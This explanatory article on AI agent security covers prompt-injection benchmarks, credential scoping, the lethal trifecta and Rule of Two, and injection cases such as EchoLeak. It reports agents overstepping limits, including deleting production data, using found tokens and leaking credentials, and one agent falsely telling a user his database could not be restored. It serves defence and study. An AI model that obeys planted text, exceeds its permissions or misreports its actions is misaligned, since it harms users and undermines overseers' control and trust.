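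The choice of test can even reverse a ranking. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. The order is reversed in OpenAI's own test of indirect attacks, with 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

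OpenAI's test uses attacks from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that the company also uses in training. Those attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol and 0.21% against Astra, a reduction by a factor of about 18. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the improvement was about threefold. The factors aren't strictly comparable because one test counts single attempts and the other counts up to 15. Even so, a model may well do better against the kind of attacker it trained with than against unfamiliar ones.

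### Rates per attempt and rates per scenario

Anthropic's card for Opus 5 also reports separate tests for coding, computer use and browsing. In the coding and computer-use tests, Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that refines its attacks by trial and error, made 200 attempts in each scenario. In the browsing test, professional testers wrote the attacks, and the agent faced ten attempts in each of 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of training. The table gives results for the models alone, without the detectors and other safeguards that lower attack success rates in Anthropic's products. In these runs, the models reasoned at length before acting, a setting Anthropic calls thinking.

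| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% of attempts; 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03%; 23 of 40 | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 31.5%; 81 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31%; 7 of 40 | 2.25%; 4 of 14 | 0.93%; 9 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45%; 8 of 40 | 0.82%; 4 of 14 | 29.7%; 71 of 129 |

Each cell gives the success rate per attempt and the number of scenarios with at least one success. Both are useful because attacks can succeed at similar rates but be spread very differently across scenarios. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded at almost the same rate per attempt in coding (0.56%) and computer use (0.54%). In coding, at least one attempt succeeded in a third of the scenarios. In computer use, all of the roughly 15 successes came in one of the 14 scenarios, where about 7.5% of attempts worked.

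In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts, but contestants found at least one working attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. The rate per attempt is the better guide to what happens when many strangers each try once, while the count of scenarios is more relevant to a company concerned about one determined attacker, who needs to succeed only once.

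The number of scenarios in which an attack succeeds also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 11 of 129 browsing scenarios and 13 of 40 coding scenarios, but the attacker had 10 attempts in browsing and 200 in coding. These counts therefore don't show that browsing is safer for Opus 5, and the attack success rate per attempt was more than six times as high in browsing.

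### More capable models are not always harder to attack

Mythos 5 is more capable than Sonnet 5, but attacks on it in browsing succeeded in 29.7% of attempts, compared with 0.93% for Sonnet 5. In computer use, Mythos 5 did better, at 0.82% against Sonnet 5's 2.25%. It also did better on Gray Swan's external benchmark, at 2.6% within 15 attempts against 5.9%. Anthropic reported that benchmark result as the best yet when it released Mythos 5, and a buyer who saw only that result might have expected the model to be unusually safe in a browser.

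Dziemian and colleagues also compared the robustness of their 13 models with their capability, measured by scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. More capable models were slightly harder to attack, but the correlation was weak (−0.31) and could easily be chance in so small a group (*p* = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the test, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. The researchers conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

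Longer reasoning doesn't have a consistent effect either. With thinking switched on, the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 fell from 17.4% to 7.0% in coding but rose from 17.8% to 31.5% in browsing. The setting made little difference for Opus 5 in any of the three tests.

Few buyers can make comparisons like these. VentureBeat observed that Anthropic broke down the results in its Opus 4.8 card by type of activity, and that other developers did not do this. If a developer publishes only one overall figure, its model could have a weakness like Mythos 5's in browsing without customers knowing.

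### What the tests leave out

Developers ran most of the recent tests on their own models and chose which results to publish. Gray Swan's benchmark is more independent because an outside company collected the attacks, but developers helped to build it. After the earlier competition, Gray Swan gave each developer the attacks that had beaten its models, to help it make those models more robust. The benchmark's scenarios are new, but some of its attacks may use ideas that the latest models were trained on, which would partly explain the low success rates.

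Shade also learned to attack the 40 coding scenarios using earlier models, before Anthropic ran it against the new ones. Its failures against Opus 5 may show that Opus 5 is robust, or only that it differs from those earlier models. For earlier cards, Anthropic addressed this problem with a bug bounty, in which outsiders attacked the latest model directly for rewards. It was still setting one up for Opus 5 when it published the card.

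Results from different companies are also hard to compare because the tested models may have different safeguards. Anthropic tested its own models on Gray Swan's benchmark without safeguards, but it reached other companies' models through their public services, which may run hidden filters. Such filters would lower the other models' measured attack success rates, so they can't explain Anthropic's lead. OpenAI's 8.5% for Astra comes from a version with safeguards, and the card doesn't give the rate without them.

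Some of the samples are very small. Attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in one of 14 computer-use scenarios, or 7%. If those 14 were a random sample of the tasks people give such an agent, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would be 0.2% to 34%. Testers choose scenarios deliberately, so the real uncertainty is larger.

These figures are also weak evidence of how well a model resists false data. Anthropic defines prompt injection as a malicious instruction hidden in a tool result, so a model with a near-zero attack success rate on these benchmarks might still send a payment to a false account number.

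Other features of the tests probably overstate the danger. Real attackers usually can't practise on an exact copy of the target, and repeated attempts may get them noticed. The browsing test also includes only environments where the agent is certain to see the attack, while most pages an agent reads outside a test contain no attack.

### Attacks on the open web

The chance that a task goes wrong because of planted text is

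P(the agent meets an attack) × P(the attack succeeds, given that the agent meets it)

The tests above expose the agent to an attack every time, so they measure how often attacks succeed but not how often agents encounter them. Evidence on how often agents encounter attacks requires looking for attacks where agents work. In April 2026, Google and the security company Forcepoint each reported injections they had found on public web pages. Google's count of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Most of the injections the two companies found were unsophisticated.

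A 32% rise every three months would triple the count in a year, but two dates are too few to establish a trend. The count measures how many attacks exist, not how many agents read them or followed their instructions.

The lack of sophistication is reassuring for users of the strongest models. In the competition, attacks that worked on a weak model almost never worked on the most resistant one, and crude text on a web page would probably fare no better. But weaker models are also widely used, and crude attacks may work on them. Attackers may also be capable of more than the web currently shows. A modest prize pool produced thousands of working attacks in three weeks, and criminals will have a stronger incentive once more agents can spend money.

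How much the second factor matters depends on scale. Suppose the invoice assistant reads 200 outside messages a day and, as an illustrative guess, one in 10,000 is an attack. It would receive about seven attacks a year. At GPT-5.6 Sol's single-attempt rate of 3.1%, one would succeed every four or five years. At Opus 5's rate of 0.2%, one would succeed in nearly 70 years. Across 10,000 companies with the same assistant, about 2,300 attacks a year would succeed at the first rate and 150 at the second.

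Nobody has published a reliable replacement for the one-in-10,000 figure. Scans of public pages can't provide one for this company because they don't cover private mailboxes, and the thief in the invoice case would send an email.

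## How do tools and credentials turn a changed decision into harm?

When a thief's email persuades the invoice assistant to pay the wrong account, no money moves until the bank accepts the order. The bank will accept it because the assistant has a valid credential for scheduling payments. This makes the assistant a confused deputy, a term David C applied to language models. The idea predates agents built on those models.

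### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Customers could run its compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file for the debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language. To let the compiler save these statistics, Tymshare's engineers gave it permission to write to any file in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

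Every check worked as its designers intended. The problem was that the compiler, which Hardy called a confused deputy, had authority from both the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, and had no way to indicate whose authority it was using for a particular file.

He also asked when the program had become wrong. The code for saving debugging output was correct when first written, but it became dangerous when engineers gave the compiler a new permission for an unrelated purpose. An assistant set up only to summarise mail can become dangerous in the same way when a company connects it to a bank account.

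Security engineers call authority ambient when a program can use it without specifying which of its permissions applies to a request. An agent has ambient authority if the harness attaches the same token to every call. For example, when the agent requests a payment, the harness adds the bank token whether the account number came from a saved payee record or a stranger's email.

Tymshare's engineers first let the compiler choose between its two authorities. But some programs needed more than two, and the rule for opening a file at one point grew to fourteen ANDs and ORs. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. Customers would give the compiler a capability for their output file, and a customer without access to the billing records would have no capability for them to give. In the invoice case, the manager would give the assistant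 permission to pay the packaging supplier's saved account, while an account number in an email would carry no permission. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post from the security company Semgrep, recommends capabilities for AI agents too. But the manager typed one sentence and never chose which files and payees the assistant could use, so someone has to turn that sentence into permissions.

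### How an agent gets its permissions

Many online services grant access through OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorize a program without sharing a password. The program requests one or more scopes, which are named sets of operations. If the user agrees on a consent screen, an authorization server issues an access token, which the program sends with each call to the service. Gmail has one scope for viewing messages and settings and another for sending email. The widest scope lets a program send email and read or permanently delete everything in the mailbox.

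Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) applies OAuth to the connection between an agent and a tool supplier's server:

1. The agent's software sends a request without a token, and the server refuses it. The refusal can list the scopes that the request needs.
2. The software opens a browser window, where the user consents, and receives a token for those scopes.
3. If the agent later tries something that the token doesn't cover, the server refuses again and names the missing scope. The software then asks the user to approve a larger token, which the standard calls step-up authorization.

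This process is optional under the protocol. Tools that run on the user's own computer normally skip it and take whatever credentials are available in their environment.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also requires each server to reject tokens meant for a different server, and advises issuing tokens that expire quickly. These rules limit what a thief can do with a stolen token. They do much less against a misled agent, which presents the right token to the right server. (The protocol's documents use "confused deputy" more narrowly, for an attack that gets a relay server to hand over access the user never approved.)

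### Why agents end up with more access than they need

Under the protocol, developers should follow the principle of least privilege, giving a program only the access its work requires, but several factors encourage them to grant more.

If a server's first refusal doesn't specify any scopes, an agent's software requests every scope on the server's published list. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* defends this on the grounds that general-purpose software lacks the information to choose scopes and that the user can decide on the consent screen. This is reasonable if the published list is short, as the standard intends, but the same document counts publishing every possible scope among the common mistakes, and a user who wants to get on with a task may approve whatever list appears.

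Permissions also accumulate. During a step-up, the software should request its earlier scopes along with the new ones. If *S*ₖ is the set of scopes after *k* requests and *R*ₖ is the set that the next operation needs, then

*S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ ∪ *R*ₖ

which can grow but never shrink. An assistant that needed to send one email in the morning may still be able to send email in the afternoon. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, explains that long tasks may require additional privileges as new information becomes available. Dropping the old ones would interrupt the work with repeated consent screens.

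Developers can avoid those interruptions by requesting every permission at the start. In the bug report *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), a user of the coding tool Cursor complained that approving one more permission meant logging out and starting again. In the forum thread *How to set Gmail OAuth for ONLY READ?*, a user of the automation tool n8n wanted a connection that could only read mail, and another user explained that the built-in connection also asked for rights to modify and compose it. These individual complaints don't show how common such problems are.

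Even a careful developer is limited by what a scope can express. *RFC 9396* (Lodderstedt, 2023), an internet standard that extends OAuth, gives the example of permission to transfer 45 euros to one merchant, which an ordinary scope can't express. The standard adds a field where a program can specify details such as the amount and the recipient.

### What the invoice assistant could do

Suppose the company's mailbox is in Gmail and the developer chose the gmail.modify scope. According to EmailEngine's *Gmail API Scopes Reference*, a program with this scope can read, send, label, move and trash messages. The table compares each of the assistant's permissions with those needed for the packaging invoice.

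| Credential | What it permits | What this invoice needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Read any message | Two messages about the invoice and its price |
| Mailbox | Send mail to any address | Nothing |
| Mailbox | Label, move or trash any message | Nothing |
| Shared drive | Read any file | The contract and its amendment |
| Shared drive | Edit any file | Nothing |
| Bank | View all past payments | Payments to this supplier, to avoid paying twice |
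| Bank | View all saved payees | This supplier's record |
| Bank | Schedule payments of up to €50,000 to any account | One payment to the supplier's saved account |

The difference between the last two columns is the access that the task doesn't need but a mistaken or misled agent could still use. If the mailbox held 40,000 messages and the drive held 10,000 files, the task would still need only two of each, but a planted instruction could send the assistant to any of the others.

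The developer could remove the three permissions that this task doesn't use by choosing read-only scopes for the mailbox and the drive. If an email then told the assistant to forward the contract to a stranger, the attempt would fail because the assistant would have no token for sending mail. But tomorrow the manager may ask the assistant to reply to the supplier, which requires permission to send mail. The technology publisher O'Reilly describes the same problem with coding agents. In one session, a person might ask an agent to summarise a file, write and run a program, and query company data. A fixed set of permissions has to cover the most demanding of these jobs, so the agent has more access than it needs during the others.

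The other five permissions are harder to narrow because the task needs part of each. The assistant looked for an earlier email about prices only because the invoice contained a revised price, so nobody could have listed that email in advance. A payment authorization could specify the payee and the amount, as Lodderstedt's extension allows, but the amount is in the invoice. So the manager would have to approve the amount after the assistant had read the supplier's text, or set a limit beforehand high enough for any plausible bill.

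Eliminating the excess would still leave some risk. An assistant that could pay only the packaging supplier could pay it the wrong amount.

### Permitted actions that are harmful together

Suppose the assistant can already read the company's shared drive, and the company adds a tool that opens web addresses so that the assistant can look up exchange rates. Both abilities are reasonable, but opening a web page can leak data, as Greshake and colleagues noted, because the address can include almost any text. If a planted instruction gets the assistant to open an address that includes a clause from the contract, the website's owner can read the clause. Both calls would pass their checks. The drive's log would show an authorized read, and the web tool's log would show a visit to a website.

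Neither service can prevent this alone, because the contract's text passes from one tool to the other through the model's context, where access tokens and scopes don't apply. Google's classification of scopes has the same limitation because it considers each scope separately. Google's *Restricted Scopes* includes read-only access to Gmail but not send-only access. This is reasonable for a program that can send mail but not read it, since it has little to leak, but an agent with both scopes can send out whatever it reads.

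The number of combinations also grows faster than the number of tools. A set of *n* operations has *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs, so the eight in the table form 56, and adding the web tool as a ninth brings the total to 72. Most of these pairs are harmless, but a company that approves tools one at a time never considers the pairs.

Security researchers at the company PromptArmor demonstrated such a sequence in Antigravity, a coding tool that Google released in 2025, according to an entry in Willison's collection of posts tagged "lethal-trifecta". Text hidden in a web page of technical guidance led the agent to collect credentials and code from the user's files and then open a malicious site in its browser.

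### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argued that an attacker can steal data from an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, so users should avoid giving one agent all three. The third ability is easy to overlook because loading an image from the web or showing the user a link to click is enough. Willison addressed users because vendors can close leaks in their own products but can't control how someone combines tools from several suppliers, a practice the Model Context Protocol encourages.

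He wrote in June 2025 that an attacker could "easily" trick such an agent. That now overstates the danger for the most resistant models, since fewer than 1% of attempts against them succeeded on Gray Swan's benchmark. The rule is still useful because it concerns what an attack can do once it succeeds.

A payment to a thief falls outside the trifecta, since no private data has to leave the company. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case by broadening the third property. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises that an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

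- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

Meta illustrates the rule with an assistant called Email-Bot, which an attacker tries to control through a spam email. The developer could remove A by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, or remove B by running it in a test environment without real data. The developer could also remove C by letting it write only to trusted recipients, or by having a person check each draft. An agent can also switch between these restrictions during a session. For example, it might browse the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

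The invoice assistant needs all three properties because it reads a document from outside the company, uses the company's bank account and makes a payment. Many other useful agents need them too. Meta's rule allows such agents only under supervision, which means that a person has to approve their actions or the developer has to find another reliable way to validate them. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning without reading it, and that approval can be disruptive or ineffective when an agent works in the background.

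The properties are also matters of degree. Meta counts Email-Bot as satisfying the rule if it writes only to trusted recipients, even though it can still communicate. The developer has to judge how tight such a restriction must be, and can get it wrong. O'Reilly describes ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce that researchers at the security company Noma disclosed in 2025. The researchers planted text in an online enquiry form, and when an employee asked the agent to process the enquiry, it sent customer records to an outside server. Salesforce restricted where the agent could send data, but its list of trusted domains included an expired one, which the researchers had bought for about five dollars.

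Willison at first welcomed Meta's rule, writing in *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) that it solved the trifecta's main problem of covering only data theft. He then added a correction because Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as safe. He argued that an agent that reads untrusted text (A) and can change things (C) may do harm even without access to private or sensitive systems. For example, an outsider's text might get an agent to publish a false notice on the company's website.

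Meta could argue that the website is a sensitive system, which would give the agent all three properties. By that standard, almost anything worth changing is sensitive, and the Rule of Two would require supervision for almost every agent that reads untrusted text and can act on it. That may be good advice, but it would rule out most of the arrangements that made the rule attractive.

Memory can also let an attack through, because the rule applies to one session at a time. In the earlier example, the assistant saved a false account number from a stranger's email in March and sent money to that account in April. Meta doesn't specify whether saving a note counts as changing state, or whether an agent's own notes count as trustworthy input. If a developer assumes that saving a note doesn't change state and that the notes are trustworthy, each session could satisfy the rule and the company would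 still pay the thief.

### What makes the harm larger

Zhao and colleagues list five aims an attacker might have: stealing data, taking unauthorized actions, redirecting money, gaining more permissions and keeping control in later sessions. How much damage any of these does depends partly on how fast the agent works and how soon someone stops it. For a series of false payments, the loss is roughly

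*H* = *v* × *r* × *T* × (1 − *q*)

where *v* is the average payment, *r* the number of payments per hour, *T* the hours until someone intervenes and *q* the share of the money that the company recovers. Suppose a thief's false invoices average €2,000, the manager looks at the account after eight hours, and the bank recovers 60% of the money. A clerk who enters five payments an hour would lose the company €32,000. An assistant that makes 30 an hour would lose it €192,000. If the manager stopped the assistant after half an hour, the loss would be €12,000.

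Whether an action can be undone depends on the action and sometimes on the scope of the program's access. A message in Gmail's trash can be recovered for a while, but a program with the widest Gmail scope can bypass the trash and delete messages permanently. Google tells developers to request that scope only if they need this ability, because narrower scopes cover everything else. A leak can't be undone. The company can replace a stolen password, but a competitor that has read a contract will still know its terms.

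The number of accounts a misled agent can reach depends on whose credential it uses. Alan Karp points out on a mailing list of the web standards body W3C that many services act for their users with a single credential of their own. That credential has to cover every resource that any user might name. If the company gave each manager's assistant the same service account, one misled assistant could reach every manager's files. An agent could also seek more access during a task by attempting an operation its token doesn't cover, which triggers a permission request. The user would see that request in the middle of a legitimate task and might approve it.

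An attack can also spread if a misled agent passes the planted text to others. Greshake and colleagues showed the first step of this in 2023, when an email caused an assistant to forward it to the user's contacts. If each misled assistant sends the text to *m* others that read it, and each of those obeys with probability *p*, the average number of new cases per case is

*R* = *m* × *p*

The attack tends to grow if *R* is above 1 and to die out if it is below 1. With 50 recipients and GPT-5.6 Sol's single-attempt rate of 3.1%, *R* would be 1.55. At Claude Opus 5's rate of 0.2%, it would be 0.1. Those rates come from tests of other attacks, so they only illustrate how strongly spread depends on a model's resistance. Companies that use the same model would also tend to fall for the same text, which makes outcomes far above or below the average more likely.

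### Three cases from entry to consequence

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a person's work emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025. In their demonstration, the attacker first emailed an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot retrieved the email along with confidential material and put some of that material in an image address in its answer. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported that it had not affected any customers. Willison lists Copilot among several products with similar weaknesses and observes that vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route the data took out. This stops a particular leak but doesn't make the model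 harder to mislead.

In 2025, the security company Invariant Labs published a demonstration that used GitHub's official server for the Model Context Protocol. GitHub hosts public and private software projects, and anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public one. In the demonstration, a planted issue caused an agent to read the user's private projects and put information from them into a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public project, where anyone could read it. As Willison points out, a single tool supplied all three parts of the trifecta. The attacker didn't need a server to receive the data, because the pull request was public. The attack also didn't require a flaw in GitHub's access checks, because the user's token covered both the public project and the private ones. The researchers used their own material, so no real data was lost.

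The third case concerns Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports research that Manifold Security published in July 2026. The agent waits for the user to click before it starts any of nine built-in tasks, but Manifold found that it didn't check whether a person had made the click. Another browser extension could forge the click and get the agent to read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity by default, and critical if the user had turned on a mode that lets the agent act without asking.

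This too was a demonstration. Getting the agent to read the data is only part of a theft, because the data would still have to reach the attacker. The case is unusual because it involved a forged click rather than planted text, so a model that ignored every instruction in an email would still have responded to it. It closely resembles the case of the Tymshare compiler, in which a customer without access to the billing records used a program that did have access.

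Real thefts of this kind may be hard to find. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance warns that requests made with a stolen token appear legitimate to the service receiving them. Requests from a misled agent would look just as legitimate, because the agent uses a token the user gave it.

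## How do agents cause harm when nobody is attacking?

An agent can misuse a valid token even when every email, file and web page it has read is genuine. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted a small software company's live database while working on something else, and no outsider had planted any text. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, call such actions overeager. In simplified notation, an action *o* is overeager if

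*o* ∉ *Q* and (*W*(*o*) ≠ ∅ or *R*(*o*) ∩ *S* ≠ ∅)

where *Q* is the set of actions that the user's request authorizes, explicitly or by implication, *W*(*o*) is what the action changes, *R*(*o*) is what it reads, and *S* is a list of sensitive places such as files of stored passwords. The agent's credentials may permit an overeager action, but the user's request doesn't cover it. Users rarely write *Q* down, so the agent has to infer it.

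### How an honest task goes wrong

The simplest mistake is to read a request too broadly. In one of Qu and colleagues' scenarios, a user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are obvious rubbish, and one is an old backup containing the only copy of some production passwords. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest. Three of the four agents in the example deleted the backup. The invoice assistant could make the same mistake by deleting unpaid invoices if the manager asked it to clear out last year's.

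Anthropic found milder overreach when it reviewed Claude Opus 5's training. The model often added fixes, tests and files that nobody had requested. In one session, a user asked how a feature worked. The model noticed a bug, considered asking whether to fix it, then fixed it without asking. It told the user and offered to undo the change, which is easy with code but often impossible with a payment.

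An agent can also respond to an error with a drastic fix, because the error blocks one route while the task is still unfinished. Suppose the bank tool refuses a payment because the company has already paid that invoice number. An assistant that mistook the refusal for a technical fault might add a letter to the number and try again. Anthropic tests for a related mistake by simulating faults in which a hasty diagnosis would lead the model to take a healthy computer out of service. Opus 5 was the first Claude model to reach the right conclusion every time. But the right conclusion was always to leave the computer alone, so a model could also score well by being reluctant to act. Anthropic believes this is why the older Opus 4.7 outscored Mythos 5.

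Sometimes an agent finds a credential and uses it because it works. For example, the assistant might have a bill that exceeds its payment limit and find the finance director's bank login in a file on the shared drive. The bank would accept that login from the assistant. An agent can also expose a credential that it legitimately needs. In a data-migration task from *SNARE* (2026), a benchmark of overeager behaviour, all four combinations of agent and model leaked production credentials, although they could have completed the task by referring to the credentials indirectly.

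### Instructions lost in a summary

An agent can also overreach because the user's instruction is no longer in its context. Harnesses usually shorten an overlong context by having the model summarise the work so far, a process called compaction. If the manager began with "don't pay anything until I've seen the list" and the summary leaves that out, the assistant may pay the bills before the manager has seen the list.

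*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in 44 real coding sessions. One model extracted 269 constraints that users had set before a compaction, and a second model checked whether each one survived in the next summary. Overall, 19% did not, or 24.5% when a model from a different family did the checking. Summaries dropped 6.2% of the constraints about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

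Salle and colleagues suggest that when a model writes a summary, it keeps the information it needs to continue but may leave out details it needs to do so correctly. An agent can recover some of the lost information from its own files. For example, it can tell from a half-built program what the user wanted built, but usually not which folder the user wanted left alone.

Losses can accumulate because each summary draws on the previous one. In a separate experiment, agents had to rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating. The harness explicitly asked for constraints to be kept, but the first summary still omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth omitted 1.93. If every rule had faced the same independent risk each time, about 2.9 would have been missing by the tenth summary, so some rules lasted better than others. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an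 average of 2.73 rules, while those by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

The cheating the researchers saw began before the first compaction, so the experiment doesn't show that losing a rule led to cheating. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives an example in which the loss came before the harm. A user asks the agent to suggest emails to delete and tells it not to act yet. The compaction summary describes the task as deleting promotional email and omits the instruction to wait, and the agent then deletes ten messages without approval.

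A model can also break an instruction that is still in its context. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes the deletion of instructions during compaction from a weakening effect, in which models follow prohibitions less reliably as a conversation gets longer. In one of Anthropic's simulated tests, Opus 5's context included a reminder that deleting data required the user's confirmation in the current turn. The model quoted the reminder in its reasoning but treated the user's earlier request to clean up a batch as confirmation, and deleted 120 jobs.

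### Three accidents

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-industry community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing, but it deleted more than 1,200 records from the production database, by Qu and colleagues' count. It then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database. According to his posts, which LatestLY reproduces, the restore function worked.

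Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent working in development had deleted production data and that this "should never be possible". The agent had access to the production database, although development work normally needs only a test copy. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its restore system and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

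**OpenClaw, February 2026.** Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, ran the OpenClaw agent on her own computer. After weeks of trying it on a small test inbox, she gave it access to her real one. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." In her account, which Willison quotes, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction.

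The agent began deleting Yue's mail in bulk. In a screenshot, she asks at 6:00 p.m. what it is doing, then sends three messages over the next three minutes telling it to stop, while it keeps running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. According to the agent's comments, it was moving old mail to the trash, so she could probably recover it. Compaction may be only part of the explanation. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue told another user that she had removed every instruction she could find telling the agent to be proactive, but that she might have missed one.

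**PocketOS, April 2026.** PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the accident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On 24 April, Cursor's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy used for testing. The events unfolded as follows:

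1. The agent met a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.
2. It looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account.
3. It sent one request to Railway, which deleted the production volume without asking for confirmation. The volume's backups disappeared with it. Crane says that this took nine seconds.

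Crane restored a three-month-old backup. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild the records from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data from its own systems, and Crane announced this on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could reverse them, and the company extended the delay to requests like the agent's.

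Crane's post emphasized the agent's "confession". The agent listed the safety rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation is plausible, but a model can write a convincing account of its behaviour whether or not the account is true. The Replit agent claimed that it "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware, but the same agent was wrong about whether Lemkin could restore his database. The record of each agent's commands is better evidence than its explanation.

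### How often agents overreach

Qu and colleagues measured how often four coding agents caused accidents in 500 scenarios. Each scenario was a harmless request with at least one trap, such as the password backup. A program checked the files and the command log after each run. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent fell into at least one trap, for the three models tested in all four agents.

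| Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands (open source) | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The same model overreached in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenHands asking before it continues. The agents also differ in their instructions and tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking. Caution didn't seem to reduce task completion much, since OpenHands completed 75% of the tasks and Claude Code 70%.

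How the user words the request also matters, though it is unclear how much. In a pilot with 76 scenarios in Claude Code, removing a paragraph that stated what the user had consented to raised the rate for GLM-4.6 from 0% to 17.1%. When the researchers varied other features of the scenarios at the same time, the difference fell to 2.6 percentage points.

The researchers kept only scenarios in which a reckless agent would fall into more traps than a careful one, so these rates don't describe ordinary work. They also ran the agents without the permission classifiers that some products offer. A person rechecked 50 runs and found that about a quarter of those the program had flagged were acceptable, all of them in one type of scenario. *SNARE* found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of harmless tasks, but it adapts its scenarios to provoke such behaviour.

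Anthropic's monitoring of Opus 5 inside the company before release gives a figure closer to ordinary use. Attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, about the same rate as for Mythos 5. These attempts served the user's task rather than a goal of the model's own. If a completion is one response from the model and a task takes 200 of them, a rate of 0.01% could still affect up to 2% of tasks. The monitored traffic also included some evaluations. The figure covers only attempts to get past a barrier, so it excludes cases where an agent deletes the wrong file with a token it was given.

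Anthropic measures reckless tool use in its behavioural audit, which puts each model through about 3,200 simulated sessions. It defines reckless tool use as consequential action that goes beyond the user's request and could be hard to reverse. Opus 5 scored significantly better on this than earlier models, but it ignored explicit constraints about as much as Opus 4.8 and slightly more than Mythos 5. The scores are averages of a judge model's ratings across scenarios that Anthropic chose, so they can be used to rank models but don't measure how often a user would lose data.

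### Why looking for malicious text doesn't help

A detector for planted instructions would have found nothing in these three cases. At PocketOS, the credential mismatch was a real error and the token was real too. In Yue's case, the problem came from a sentence missing from the context, which a detector could not have inspected.

If *a* is the share of tasks that contain an attack, the chance of a harmful departure *d* is

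P(*d*) = *a* × P(*d* | attack) + (1 − *a*) × P(*d* | no attack)

A perfect detector would eliminate harm from attacks but not harm from the agent's own mistakes, which may be larger for a company whose model resists attacks well. In the earlier example, an assistant built on Opus 5 would fall for an attack about once in 70 years. If it also paid 2,000 invoices a year and, without being attacked, got one in 10,000 wrong, it would make such a mistake once every five years. Both figures rest on guesses, but a company that counts only attacks could miss most of its risk.

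A limit on an agent's actions works on both terms because it doesn't depend on why the agent acts. Lemkin's data would have survived if the agent could have reached only a test database. Yue's agent only needed to read her mail to suggest deletions, so a read-only token would have kept her inbox intact even after the agent lost the instruction. A token that could change domains but not delete storage would have prevented the deletion at PocketOS.

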